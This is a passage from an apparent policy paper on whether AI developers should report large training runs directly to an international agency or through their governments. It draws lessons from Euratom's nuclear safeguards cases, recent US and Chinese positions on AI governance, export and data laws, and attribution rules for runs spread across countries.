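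Article 83 lets the Commission impose four sanctions on companies, the mildest of which is a warning. It can also withdraw benefits such as financial help, put a company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. It cannot impose a fine, although it can fine AI developers under the AI Act.

Even this direct system depends on national governments. They have to agree on the administrators, get inspectors into a plant after a court order, and make sure companies comply with sanctions. If a government fails to end a breach, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice.

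### A pallet flown to Seattle

The best-documented case began on 8 May 1990 at the Advanced Nuclear Fuels plant in Lingen, West Germany, when somebody left a pallet outside near the store for empty containers and forgot about it. The pallet held three boxes containing about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material.

Three days later, another employee assumed that the containers were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels with labels for empty containers, and sent them on an ordinary lorry. They flew from Luxembourg to Seattle and reached the parent company's plant in Richland, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium on 15 May. The German company, which had not noticed that anything was missing, told the Commission the next day, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990).

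By the formula above, the boxes held less than a fifth of an effective kilogram, well below the general limit for advance notice. But the Commission's rules for the Lingen plant also required notice of smaller exports, so the company had broken the export rules as well as the record-keeping rules.

The Commission accepted that this was an accident but considered a warning too mild. It placed the company's safeguards work under administrators for four months and gave them access to every document and the power to give orders to managers and staff. The German government agreed in a letter of 15 August (European Commission, 1990), and the administrators' term began on 21 August.

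The company appealed on 6 October. Under the Euratom treaty, an appeal automatically suspends a sanction unless the Court of Justice orders otherwise. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) reinstated the sanction on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators' term ended. The company had told the judges that it did not object to the administrators finishing their work, so the suspension probably did little harm. A less cooperative company could have appealed on the first day and kept the administrators out for months.

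The Commission installed the administrators about three months after it heard of the export. That was reasonably quick for a sanction of this kind, but the hypothetical eight-week training run would have ended by then. An AI agency would need the power to impose a temporary order within days, and an appeal should not automatically suspend that order.

Two years later, the Commission gave only a warning to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body that ran the Dounreay site in Scotland. Inspectors had twice told the operator about unrecorded transfers of uranium in 1991. That November, the stock differed so much from the books that the operator shut the plant. A recount in February 1992 reduced the gap to a level that measurement error could explain, according to the *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (European Commission, 1992).

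The Commission gave Dounreay a lighter sanction for months of bad records than it gave Lingen for one lost pallet. Its reason was that the Dounreay plant had stopped and could not repeat its mistakes for the moment, whereas Lingen was still shipping containers.

### The pond at Sellafield

Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, was a much harder case. Spent reactor fuel stored in ponds in its B30 building had corroded and left sludge on the floor. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ponds probably held 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, including about 400 kilograms in the sludge. Inspectors could not see well enough through the water, or stay long enough in the radiation, to check the amount. According to Greenpeace, the Commission's legal assessment found continuous breaches since the mid-1980s.

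In March 2004 the Commission ordered the British government to present a plan for fixing the problem by 1 June, according to the European Commission's *Nuclear safeguards* (2004). The energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complained that the plan contained "no clear timetable", Mahony reports in *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*. In September the Commission decided to take Britain to the Court of Justice, the first such referral under the Euratom treaty.

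The British government had told Parliament that it would measure the material as workers removed it during decommissioning, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of debates. More than a year after the referral, an Irish minister told the Oireachtas (2005), Ireland's parliament, that the dispute was still going on.

The Sellafield dispute is good evidence for direct filing, even though a court order could not have made the water clear or the radiation safe. The British government owned the company that ran the site, so a state declaration would have had the government reporting on its own company's accounts, with good reason to play down the problem. Governments reporting to an AI agency would have the same conflict of interest if they owned a developer or depended heavily on one.

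In February 2006 the Commission also warned the company itself, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, about poor accounting and reporting, including at Thorp, a plant that reprocessed spent fuel. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) did not find that any material had gone missing or been diverted. The company had four months to fix the problems and another six to prove that the remedies worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*.

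The company's court challenge in April 2006 suspended the warning. The two sides then paused the case and worked out a programme of improvements. The Commission checked the results on site and withdrew the warning in August 2009, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the Polish summary of its decision.

Britain's safety regulator, meanwhile, had prosecuted the company over a leak at Thorp, where about 83,000 litres of dissolved spent fuel escaped from the pipework and nobody noticed for eight months. In October 2006 a British court fined the company £500,000. The national authorities had therefore secured a fine while the Commission's warning was still on hold, though the comparison is rough because the charge concerned safety, not accounting. The Commission got the improvements it wanted after three and a half years.

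### Passing the figures to the IAEA

Euratom's members also belong to the worldwide nuclear system. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement* (1973), known as INFCIRC/193, is an agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom members without nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1977 and now covers 26 countries. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement.

Under INFCIRC/193, the Commission does much of what a national authority does elsewhere. Operators report to the Commission, which passes the information to the IAEA. According to the preamble in the Tractatenblad (1973), the Dutch treaty series, Euratom already had its own accounting system, inspectors and sanctions, so the IAEA could build on an existing system.

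Euratom is therefore a precedent for companies filing directly with a regional body, but not with a global one. A German fuel company files with the Commission, not the IAEA. An AI registry could copy this arrangement fairly easily in Europe, where the AI Office already receives notices from developers. The Office could forward them to a world agency, while other countries made their own declarations.

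A later agreement, in force since 2004, requires countries to give the IAEA information about more of their nuclear activities. Of the 13 members at the time that had no nuclear weapons, ten let the European Commission collect and submit this extra information, though they remained responsible for its accuracy. Austria, Finland and Sweden chose to submit their own. Many declarations reached the Commission late, but it met every IAEA deadline for the ten countries, according to the Commission's *Summary of the activities carried out during 2004 and 2005* (2006).

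Having two inspectorates caused problems for years. At some plants, Euratom inspectors did the work while IAEA inspectors watched, and at others the two worked as a joint team. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials, wrote that these arrangements took more inspection effort than the agencies wanted. A joint review in 1991 found a great deal of duplication and far more inspection than the IAEA carried out elsewhere.

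In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", under which they would plan inspections together, use the same methods and instruments, and give each task to one person where possible. The IAEA says it still did everything its own standards required and drew its own conclusions.

The agencies had worked under the joint agreement for 15 years by then. If a regional office and a world agency both checked training runs, they would need to divide the work from the start. Otherwise they could send their scarce experts to the same few data centres and leave others unchecked.

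### Britain builds its own system

Britain left Euratom along with the EU in January 2020 and stopped applying Euratom's rules at the end of that year. British operators, which had reported to the Commission, now report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and Britain reports to the IAEA. Britain therefore moved from direct filing to state declarations while its plants and material stayed the same.

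The change of route hardly altered the operators' duties. The UK Government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) cover technical descriptions, programmes of activities, accounting records, monthly stock changes and material balances, in much the same order as Euratom's rules. They also provide for an accountancy and control plan. The larger change was that a British regulator, rather than an international one, would judge whether the accounts were good enough.

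Building the new system took almost four years. The government announced in January 2017 that Britain would leave Euratom, and Parliament passed a Nuclear Safeguards Act in June 2018. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had to recruit and train inspectors and set up a database for operators' reports. It warned in 2017 that it could not match Euratom's standards by March 2019, the original leaving date, but the transition period and the delay to Brexit gave it another 21 months. Britain also needed new agreements with the IAEA and with suppliers such as the United States, Canada and Australia. It now pays for its inspectorate alone, while the EU budget funds Euratom's.

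Britain started with an experienced nuclear regulator and operators who already knew the forms. A country that had left all its AI filings to an international agency might have neither if it quit the registry or the agency collapsed. It would then know little about the training runs on its territory until it built its own office. That is a good reason for developers to send a full copy of each filing to a national authority from the beginning, even if the international agency does the checking.

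### Uranium and training runs

Euratom works partly because its members share a court. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over appeals against sanctions, so the Court can reconsider a penalty in full as well as check whether the Commission followed the law. Companies can trust that an independent court will hear their case, and national authorities have to carry out its decision. A world agency for AI would need its own tribunal, and both the United States and China would have to accept its rulings.

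Shared ownership is probably less important. The treaty makes enriched uranium and plutonium the property of the Community, which fits with the Commission's power to take them away. But companies can use the material freely once they have obtained it properly, and the disputes at Lingen, Dounreay and Sellafield did not depend on who owned it. An AI agency would not own chips or model weights, but it could inspect, warn or appoint administrators if its members gave it those powers.

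Nuclear plants are also few and slow to build, so the Commission can learn about them years before they open. Developers can plan a training run in far less time, but the largest data centres are big construction projects too, so Euratom's two-stage system might suit those data centres. The owner of a 20,000-chip cluster would describe it to the agency at the design stage, and the developer would then send a much shorter notice before each large run. This would work less well for small runs, because a university can buy a few dozen chips without building anything.

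Inspectors can check uranium against a company's records, and this would be the hardest part of Euratom to replace in a system for reporting AI training runs. At Lingen, a radiation check caught what the company's records had missed, and at Dounreay, workers could wash out the equipment and count again. A radiation check would not detect a copy of a model's weights sent to the wrong country, and inspectors cannot recount a finished training run in the same way. Even physical material cannot always be checked, since the plutonium in B30 stayed in one building for decades and inspectors still could not measure it.

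## Whether states would accept companies reporting abroad

The six governments that founded Euratom let an international office deal directly with their nuclear operators. But those countries were neighbours, wanted American uranium, and had young nuclear industries. A worldwide AI registry would mean asking much the same of the United States and China, which are rivals and already have the world's leading AI developers.

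Governments could object that direct filing infringes sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs, in four ways. They might lose control over their own companies. The filings might expose strategic technology. Officials whom no public can vote out might end up making the rules. And companies might gain a place in international affairs that governments think belongs to states.

Only some of these objections depend on whether companies or states file the reports. A government that opposes any international oversight of AI will reject state declarations too, and this is roughly the United States' position.

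### The American position

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes him as rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

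Kratsios (2026) gave the reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a speech in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and described some international efforts as "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also offered other countries American AI systems that would keep their sensitive data "within your borders and within your control". After making that offer, the US administration would find it awkward to let its own developers send their training plans to an office abroad.

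The US position hardened in September 2026. A White House official said the United States would ask the G20, a group of large economies, to create no new institutions for governing AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

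Trump sounded more flexible in November. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the television programme 60 Minutes, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But he did not want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He wrongly said that China had no such restrictions. Chinese developers must already file information about many public AI services with their regulator.

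However, domestic guardrails need not involve a foreign office. Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord in September that includes internal and external reviews, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The administration does make exceptions. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the government was talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By October the Center on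 International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between the two countries on such incidents.

This fits the wider pattern described in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (Romero and Patrick, 2026), which finds that the US administration has a mixed record with international bodies and has deliberately shifted towards bargaining with one country at a time. An incident notice involves much less than a registry of training plans, but Washington would probably still find a notice from one government to another easier to accept than a filing by OpenAI to a world agency.

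### China, and the governments that want a new body

China supports international oversight in principle, as long as states run it. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and called for a broadly agreed global framework. He also said every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

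China has also helped to found its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance, which is a very different task from collecting reports on training runs. If it ever did collect them, it would more naturally ask governments than companies, because it is an intergovernmental body. American developers would be unlikely to report to it, whether directly or through their government.

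Apart from the United States, Russia takes the narrowest view of international oversight among the governments that spoke at the Security Council. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that any dialogue should be between governments, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, wanted common rules and a global mechanism within the UN.

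In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission urged UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Their call comes closest to a request for an organisation that could house a registry. They did not specify who would report to that body, although they asked governments and regional bodies to share reports of serious incidents. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc noted. So the governments most willing to accept a verifying body mostly have few of the largest training runs to report.

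Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Either companies or governments could make the disclosures. The G20 cannot compel anyone, so developers would have to report under the compact only if national laws required it.

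### What Altman and Amodei asked for

The day after Trump's speech, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for more international cooperation than their own government wanted. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about threats.

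Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests, a system for reporting serious incidents, and ways for states to assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments.

Neither list, as Xinhua reported it, included advance notice of training runs. Amodei's proposal on verification gives the main role to states. The two companies have shown they will work with international bodies, but this doesn't show that they have asked to file reports with one.

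### Control over national companies

Reporting to an international body does not reduce a home government's power over a company. If an American developer notified an agency in Geneva of the hypothetical run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Congress could still regulate the run and an American court could still stop it. American developers already answer questions from the European Commission, and the United States has kept its authority over them.

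A company may face conflicting demands from the agency and its own government. For example, the agency might ask how the company protects its model's weights, and the government might order it not to reply. The company must then disobey one of them. If the agency can impose fines, the government may see its own company fined for obeying government orders.

The Trump administration would probably object to companies reporting to an international body, because it uses its power over AI developers freely and has little reason to share it. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

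State declarations largely avoid the problem of companies answering to two authorities, because the government reports to the international agency and the company answers only to its government. The government would still lose some freedom, since it would have to make its developers report even if it preferred to leave them alone.

### When a filing counts as an export

American export rules cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" roughly as the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company exports technology by emailing it abroad or by showing it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). If a developer sent technical documents to Geneva and a Chinese analyst at the agency opened them, this could count as one transfer to Switzerland and another to China. If either transfer needed a licence that nobody had, the developer could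 break American law by obeying the treaty.

Whether a company would need an export licence to report abroad depends largely on what the filing contains. A start date, a FLOP total and the name of a data centre don't reveal how to build anything, so they would probably not need one. Training code, the design of a custom chip or the weights themselves are much more likely to need one. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, as part of a broader set of controls called the diffusion framework. Trump repealed the framework, as Kratsios noted. That removed the most obvious obstacle, but controls on advanced chip technology remain.

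Washington could deal with the rest by exempting the agency from its export rules. Those rules already exempt some equipment and software that exporters send to the IAEA, Euratom or the OPCW for inspections. An exemption for a world agency would be harder politically, because it would cover staff from countries that the controls are meant to restrict.

Chinese law could stop a direct filing more easily. Under the 2021 Data Security Law and related rules, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, which is roughly data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. China's internet regulator has 45 working days, or at least nine weeks, to complete the assessment and can extend it, so the assessment could take longer than the hypothetical eight-week run.

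Rules from 2024 let companies assume that their data are not "important" unless officials have told them otherwise or published a notice. Officials could therefore block filings about training runs by classifying them as important. They could also approve a routine form in advance, because a successful assessment is valid for three years.

The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An international agency that could punish developers might count as a law-enforcement body. China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as military matters. Companies cannot lawfully send secrets abroad without permission, and a developer may not know which details of a training run officials consider secret, so a sensible company would ask before filing. In practice,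 a Chinese company's direct report would go through the government first.

These laws restrict companies far more than they restrict the governments that made them. Either government could authorise its own declaration. But the fear of exposure applies to state declarations too, because the same foreign analysts would read the same facts. The main difference is that a government could decide what to leave out from its own declaration.

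### Rules from officials nobody elected

In New Delhi, Kratsios objected to AI being "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". If an international agency lowered its reporting threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, university laboratories in Ohio might have to report, and voters there could not remove the officials responsible. Voters still couldn't remove them if the US government filed on the laboratories' behalf, so the objection applies about equally to reporting by companies and by states.

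Governments can limit the problem by keeping a say over changes. An AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical amendments. If the OPCW's executive council recommends a change, it counts as approved unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified of the approval. This gives elected governments a chance to object, but even an unopposed change takes about nine months, which is slow for AI, though much faster than passing new legislation in every country.

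Accountability is also a reason not to leave developers alone. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and should involve governments accountable to their people, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). A year earlier, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Council against ceding national sovereignty to companies, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Voters did not elect the executives who decide on training runs. That is a good reason to make those executives report to somebody, but it supports reporting to a national office as much as to an international one.

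### Companies beside states

Russia's demand for dialogue between governments reflects an old idea that international bodies are for states. Companies that file directly with such a body deal with it regularly. They receive its questions, comment on its forms and may challenge its decisions, as seabed-mining contractors have done in an international tribunal.

A duty to file reports would not by itself make a company the equal of a state. Its standing would come from the rights attached to that duty, such as a right to sue. A treaty could leave those rights out and let only the home state bring a complaint, although a company would then have no way to complain under the treaty if its government refused to take up its case.

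Governments may worry more about companies' influence than about their formal rank. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council a day after Trump rejected much of what they wanted. If developers also reported directly to an international agency, the agency and a few large companies could settle reporting practices between themselves before governments heard about them.

Access would probably be uneven too. According to Roytburg, the Council also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements, but all the company heads 尚 and 谭 list as speakers came from American firms. Beijing could reasonably fear that an agency dealing with companies would hear mostly from American ones.

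State declarations address this objection better than they address the others, because a company deals only with its own government. Companies could still influence what that government declares, but other states would not have to treat the companies as participants.

### Terms that might win consent

Supporters of direct filing can reply that a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to such filing by treaty. In the 1923 Wimbledon case, Germany had kept a British steamship out of the Kiel Canal despite a treaty that opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by making a treaty that limits its freedom, because the right to make such commitments is part of being sovereign.

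That is a good answer to a government that claims a treaty would be illegitimate, but it gives an unwilling government no reason to sign. It also doesn't help with states whose companies have to file under a foreign law, such as the United States, which never consented to the EU's AI Act.

A right to leave would make it easier for states to consent. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. A state could leave an AI registry to train a model in private, but its notice would at least alert the other members.

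A minimal form would reveal less. For the hypothetical run, it might give only the developer's name, the country, the start date and a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The national authority would keep the number of parameters, the training data and the safety plan. American export rules would probably allow this, and Chinese officials could approve it more easily than a long technical report. However, the agency could no longer check the compute figure by multiplying parameters by tokens.

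The treaty could also require the developer to send its government a copy of the filing, as Euratom's rules do. But if the copy arrives at the same time as the international body receives the filing, the government can't withhold information it considers dangerous to disclose.

Governments worried about revealing sensitive details to an international agency would want to review filings first. A developer might send its form to the national authority five working days before it goes to the agency, and the authority could remove those details. Officials might use the review to delay filings or strip out their content, which is the interference that direct filing is supposed to prevent. To reduce that risk, the treaty could treat a form as approved if the authority doesn't respond in time, limit removals to a few named kinds of information, and require the form to show which fields the government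 had blanked out.

Even with those limits, prior review would make direct filing similar to a state declaration, because the government would see the form first, could change it, and would find it hard to disown afterwards. That may be unavoidable for China, whose laws already lean towards requiring official approval. Direct filing would still have an advantage, since the developer would sign the form and be liable for what it wrote, and the agency could ask the government to explain the blanks.

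## Which state answers for a multinational developer or a run on rented computers

State declarations need an attribution rule to determine which state must declare a given run. A government has to know that a run is its responsibility before it can review the company's filing or sign a declaration of its own. This is obvious when an American company trains a model in its own data centre in Texas, but much less obvious when the developer belongs to a foreign parent and rents chips in several other countries.

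A developer in country A, owned by a company in country B, might train a model with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in rented data centres in countries C, D and E. Each host country would handle a third of the work, or 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would keep about 33,000 H100s busy for eight weeks at half their top speed. The whole run would be well over the treaty's declaration threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but no host country's share would reach it.

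### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is to make the state where the developer is incorporated responsible for reporting. International law uses this test to decide which state can bring a claim on a company's behalf. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain, saying that most of the shareholders were Belgian. In 1970 the International Court of Justice ruled by 15 votes to one that Belgium could not bring the case. That right belonged to Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office. The judges thought that letting shareholders' states sue would cause confusion, because shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands.

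The case concerned a state's right to protect a company, not a duty to report on one. But a registry also needs to make clear which state answers for a company, and a company normally has only one state of incorporation, which anyone can look up. In the example, A would declare the whole run.

Incorporating a company is cheap, so a group could set up its developer in whichever member state scrutinizes developers least. Even when a group has no such motive, the place of incorporation can be a poor guide to who is in charge. Alibaba and ByteDance, for instance, have their holding companies in the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory. If one of those holding companies were the developer, Britain might have to declare a run planned in Hangzhou or Beijing.

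A rule based on the headquarters of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group, is harder to avoid because a large company can't easily move its head office. The parent can also order its subsidiaries to hand over information. B would declare the run, so the agency would again get one declaration, or none if B has not joined the treaty.

Attribution could instead depend on where people direct the run, which fits best with the idea that the developer is whoever decides on it. But suppose research chiefs in state B chose the design and could stop the training, while engineers in state A started the run and monitored it. Both states might declare the run, or each might leave it to the other. Tax treaties long used a similar test, the place of effective management, to decide which of two states a company was resident in. In 2017 the OECD replaced this test in its model treaty with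 case-by-case talks between tax authorities. Such talks would take too long for a training run.

The location of the computers is easier to establish, and the host government can inspect them. However, if C, D and E each count only the computation on their own territory, all three stay below the threshold and none declares the run. If each has to count the whole run, the agency gets three declarations of 2.4 × 10²⁶. Unless the declarations share an identifier, the agency might count them as three runs totalling 7.2 × 10²⁶.

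Finally, the state where the compute provider is based could declare the run. If one company from a sixth country, F, owns all three data centres, F's government can see the full amount. If a separate local company owns each one, each government sees only its own company's share, and the run again goes undeclared.

| Rule | Who declares | Declarations | If B has not joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
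| Place of incorporation | A | One | One, from A |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | B | One | None |
| Where people direct the run | A, B, both or neither | None, one or two | One at most, from A |
| Location of the computers, counting each state's share | Nobody | None | None |
| Location of the computers, counting the whole run | C, D and E | Three | Three |
| Provider's base, with one provider in F | F | One | One, from F |
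| Provider's base, with a local provider in each host country | Nobody | None | None |

The last column matters because B could easily be the United States or China, where most leading developers are headquartered. If they stayed out, a registry that relied only on the parent's state could miss most of the runs it was set up to record.

A treaty can also use several links at once, as the IAEA's template does with territory, jurisdiction and control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield asks how a government can oversee both runs on its territory and runs by companies with headquarters there. In the example, that would bring in B, C, D and E. Overlap seems better than a gap, because the agency can merge duplicate declarations but has nothing to work from if nobody declares the run. Still, four governments with the same duty may each assume that another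 has declared it.

### Training abroad and across several sites

Chinese developers already train models outside China. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia in late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They typically leased data centres from non-Chinese owners, which American export controls allowed at the time. The practice grew after the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, in April 2025. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American bans, was an exception and trained its models in China.

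Chinese companies can't move private data out of the country, so they have to customise models for Chinese clients inside China. A developer might therefore do the main training in Malaysia and some of the fine-tuning in Hangzhou. Under a location rule, Malaysia and China would each have records of only part of the model's training.

In July 2026 Kratsios said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to the Chinese magazine Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). If that is right, China would declare the run under a rule based on incorporation or headquarters, and Thailand would declare it under one based on where the chips are. The United States would probably want both countries to declare it.

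Commercial records can also point to the wrong country. About 22% of Nvidia's revenue came from customers billed in Singapore, but Caijing reports that more than 99% of the equipment billed there went elsewhere, and that large cloud companies distributed it to data centres around South-East Asia. An official relying on invoices would greatly overestimate the number of chips in Singapore.

The offshore trade in rented chips may now shrink. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies hurried to rent Nvidia chips abroad in early November because they expected new American limits. The United States imposed the limits within days. By 1 December Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

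American developers have been expanding in the Gulf. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. They planned to open the first fifth of it in 2026. xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-backed company. These data centres can serve users as well as train models, so they might not host any large training runs. But if OpenAI carried out such a run in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates would be the host state, and the parent company would be in the United States, which might not have joined the treaty.

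There is also good evidence that developers split single runs between sites, though mostly within one company's network. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres. OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Later that year Microsoft linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that both could work on the same training run. None of these companies said that a run had crossed a national border.

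In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect did a much smaller training run using computers on three continents, supplied by 30 independent contributors. The company trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, or one four-thousandth of the compute in the example. The run shows that training can be spread out this way, but not that it could be as efficient at the largest scale.

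In this kind of training, each site usually keeps its own copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. The sites regularly exchange updates to keep their copies the same. C would therefore end up with the whole model on its territory even though it had hosted only a third of the computation. This seems a strong reason for host states to count the whole run, because a thief who broke into the data centre in C could steal the whole model.

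*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, warns that an international limit on large runs would itself encourage splitting them across sites. Without a limit, developers would probably keep their runs in a few big data centres, but someone trying to break the rules could spread a run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. The run in the example needs about 100,000 H100s, or 20 such sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips, and might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, but would exchange updates too slowly to take part in a distributed run. This data limit would also make attribution easier, because it would tend to keep each run in one place.

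### How aviation assigns airlines to states

Airlines pose a similar problem, since they can lease aircraft from one country and fly them between two others. Under CORSIA, an international scheme for offsetting carbon emissions from flights, every airline needs a state to report its emissions to. States then report to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body.

ICAO's *Annex 16 Environmental Protection Volume IV* (2023) first assigns each flight to an airline. If the flight plan contains an airline's three-letter ICAO code, the flight belongs to that airline. If it contains the aircraft's registration mark instead, the flight belongs to the company whose operating certificate lists that aircraft. If neither rule identifies an airline, the aircraft's owner counts as the airline. The state where the aircraft is registered can then make the owner provide the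 information needed to identify the real operator.

Three more tests assign the airline to a state:

1. If it has an ICAO code, it belongs to the state that requested the code.
2. If it has no code, it belongs to the state that issued its operating certificate.
3. If it has neither, it belongs to the state where it is legally registered.

Officials stop at the first test that gives an answer, so an airline can't end up with two states. ICAO publishes the results in *CORSIA Aeroplane Operator to State Attributions* (2024), which lists WestJet under Canada because of its code, WJA, and TAG Aviation Asia under China because of its place of registration. Britain wrote much the same tests into the *Air Navigation (Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation) Order 2021* (2021). An airline that belongs to Britain has to tell its regulator so, and the government sends ICAO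 a list of all such airlines.

Several details would suit an AI registry. When an airline moves to a new state, the old one remains responsible for it until the next three-year compliance period begins. A registry could likewise fix the responsible state when a run starts, so that a developer could not change it by moving its registered office during the run. The registry could also adapt the fallback to the aircraft's owner. If nobody can identify the developer, the compute provider could count as the developer until it names its customer.

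CORSIA also lets one state do the administrative work for another, though not the enforcement. A country that hosts one large run a year could use a neighbour's office instead of building its own.

The scheme handles corporate groups less well. A parent airline can report together with a subsidiary only if it wholly owns the subsidiary, both are registered in the same state, and that state approves. For example, ICAO's list has separate entries for LATAM's main airline and its Chilean cargo airline. Separate reporting does little harm in aviation because splitting up an airline is expensive, but an AI developer could split a run among three new subsidiaries with some paperwork.

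Airlines also need their certificates to fly, but developers need no licence to train a model, so a registry would have to issue its own codes for them.

### Tax reports and jointly launched satellites

Under international tax standards that the OECD and the G20 agreed in 2015, a multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million has to report its revenue, profits, taxes and staff for each country where it operates. The group's ultimate parent files one report with its own tax authority, which shares it with the authorities in other countries where the group has companies.

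The rules also let another country demand the report from a local subsidiary if the parent company's country doesn't require one, has no working agreement to share it, or persistently fails to share it. To avoid several such demands, the group can name one subsidiary to file for the whole group.

In the example, B would normally receive the parent's report and pass it on. If B were outside the treaty, A could demand the report from the subsidiary. C, D and E could not, because the group only rents computers there and has no company to ask. An AI registry would have to let them ask the compute providers instead.

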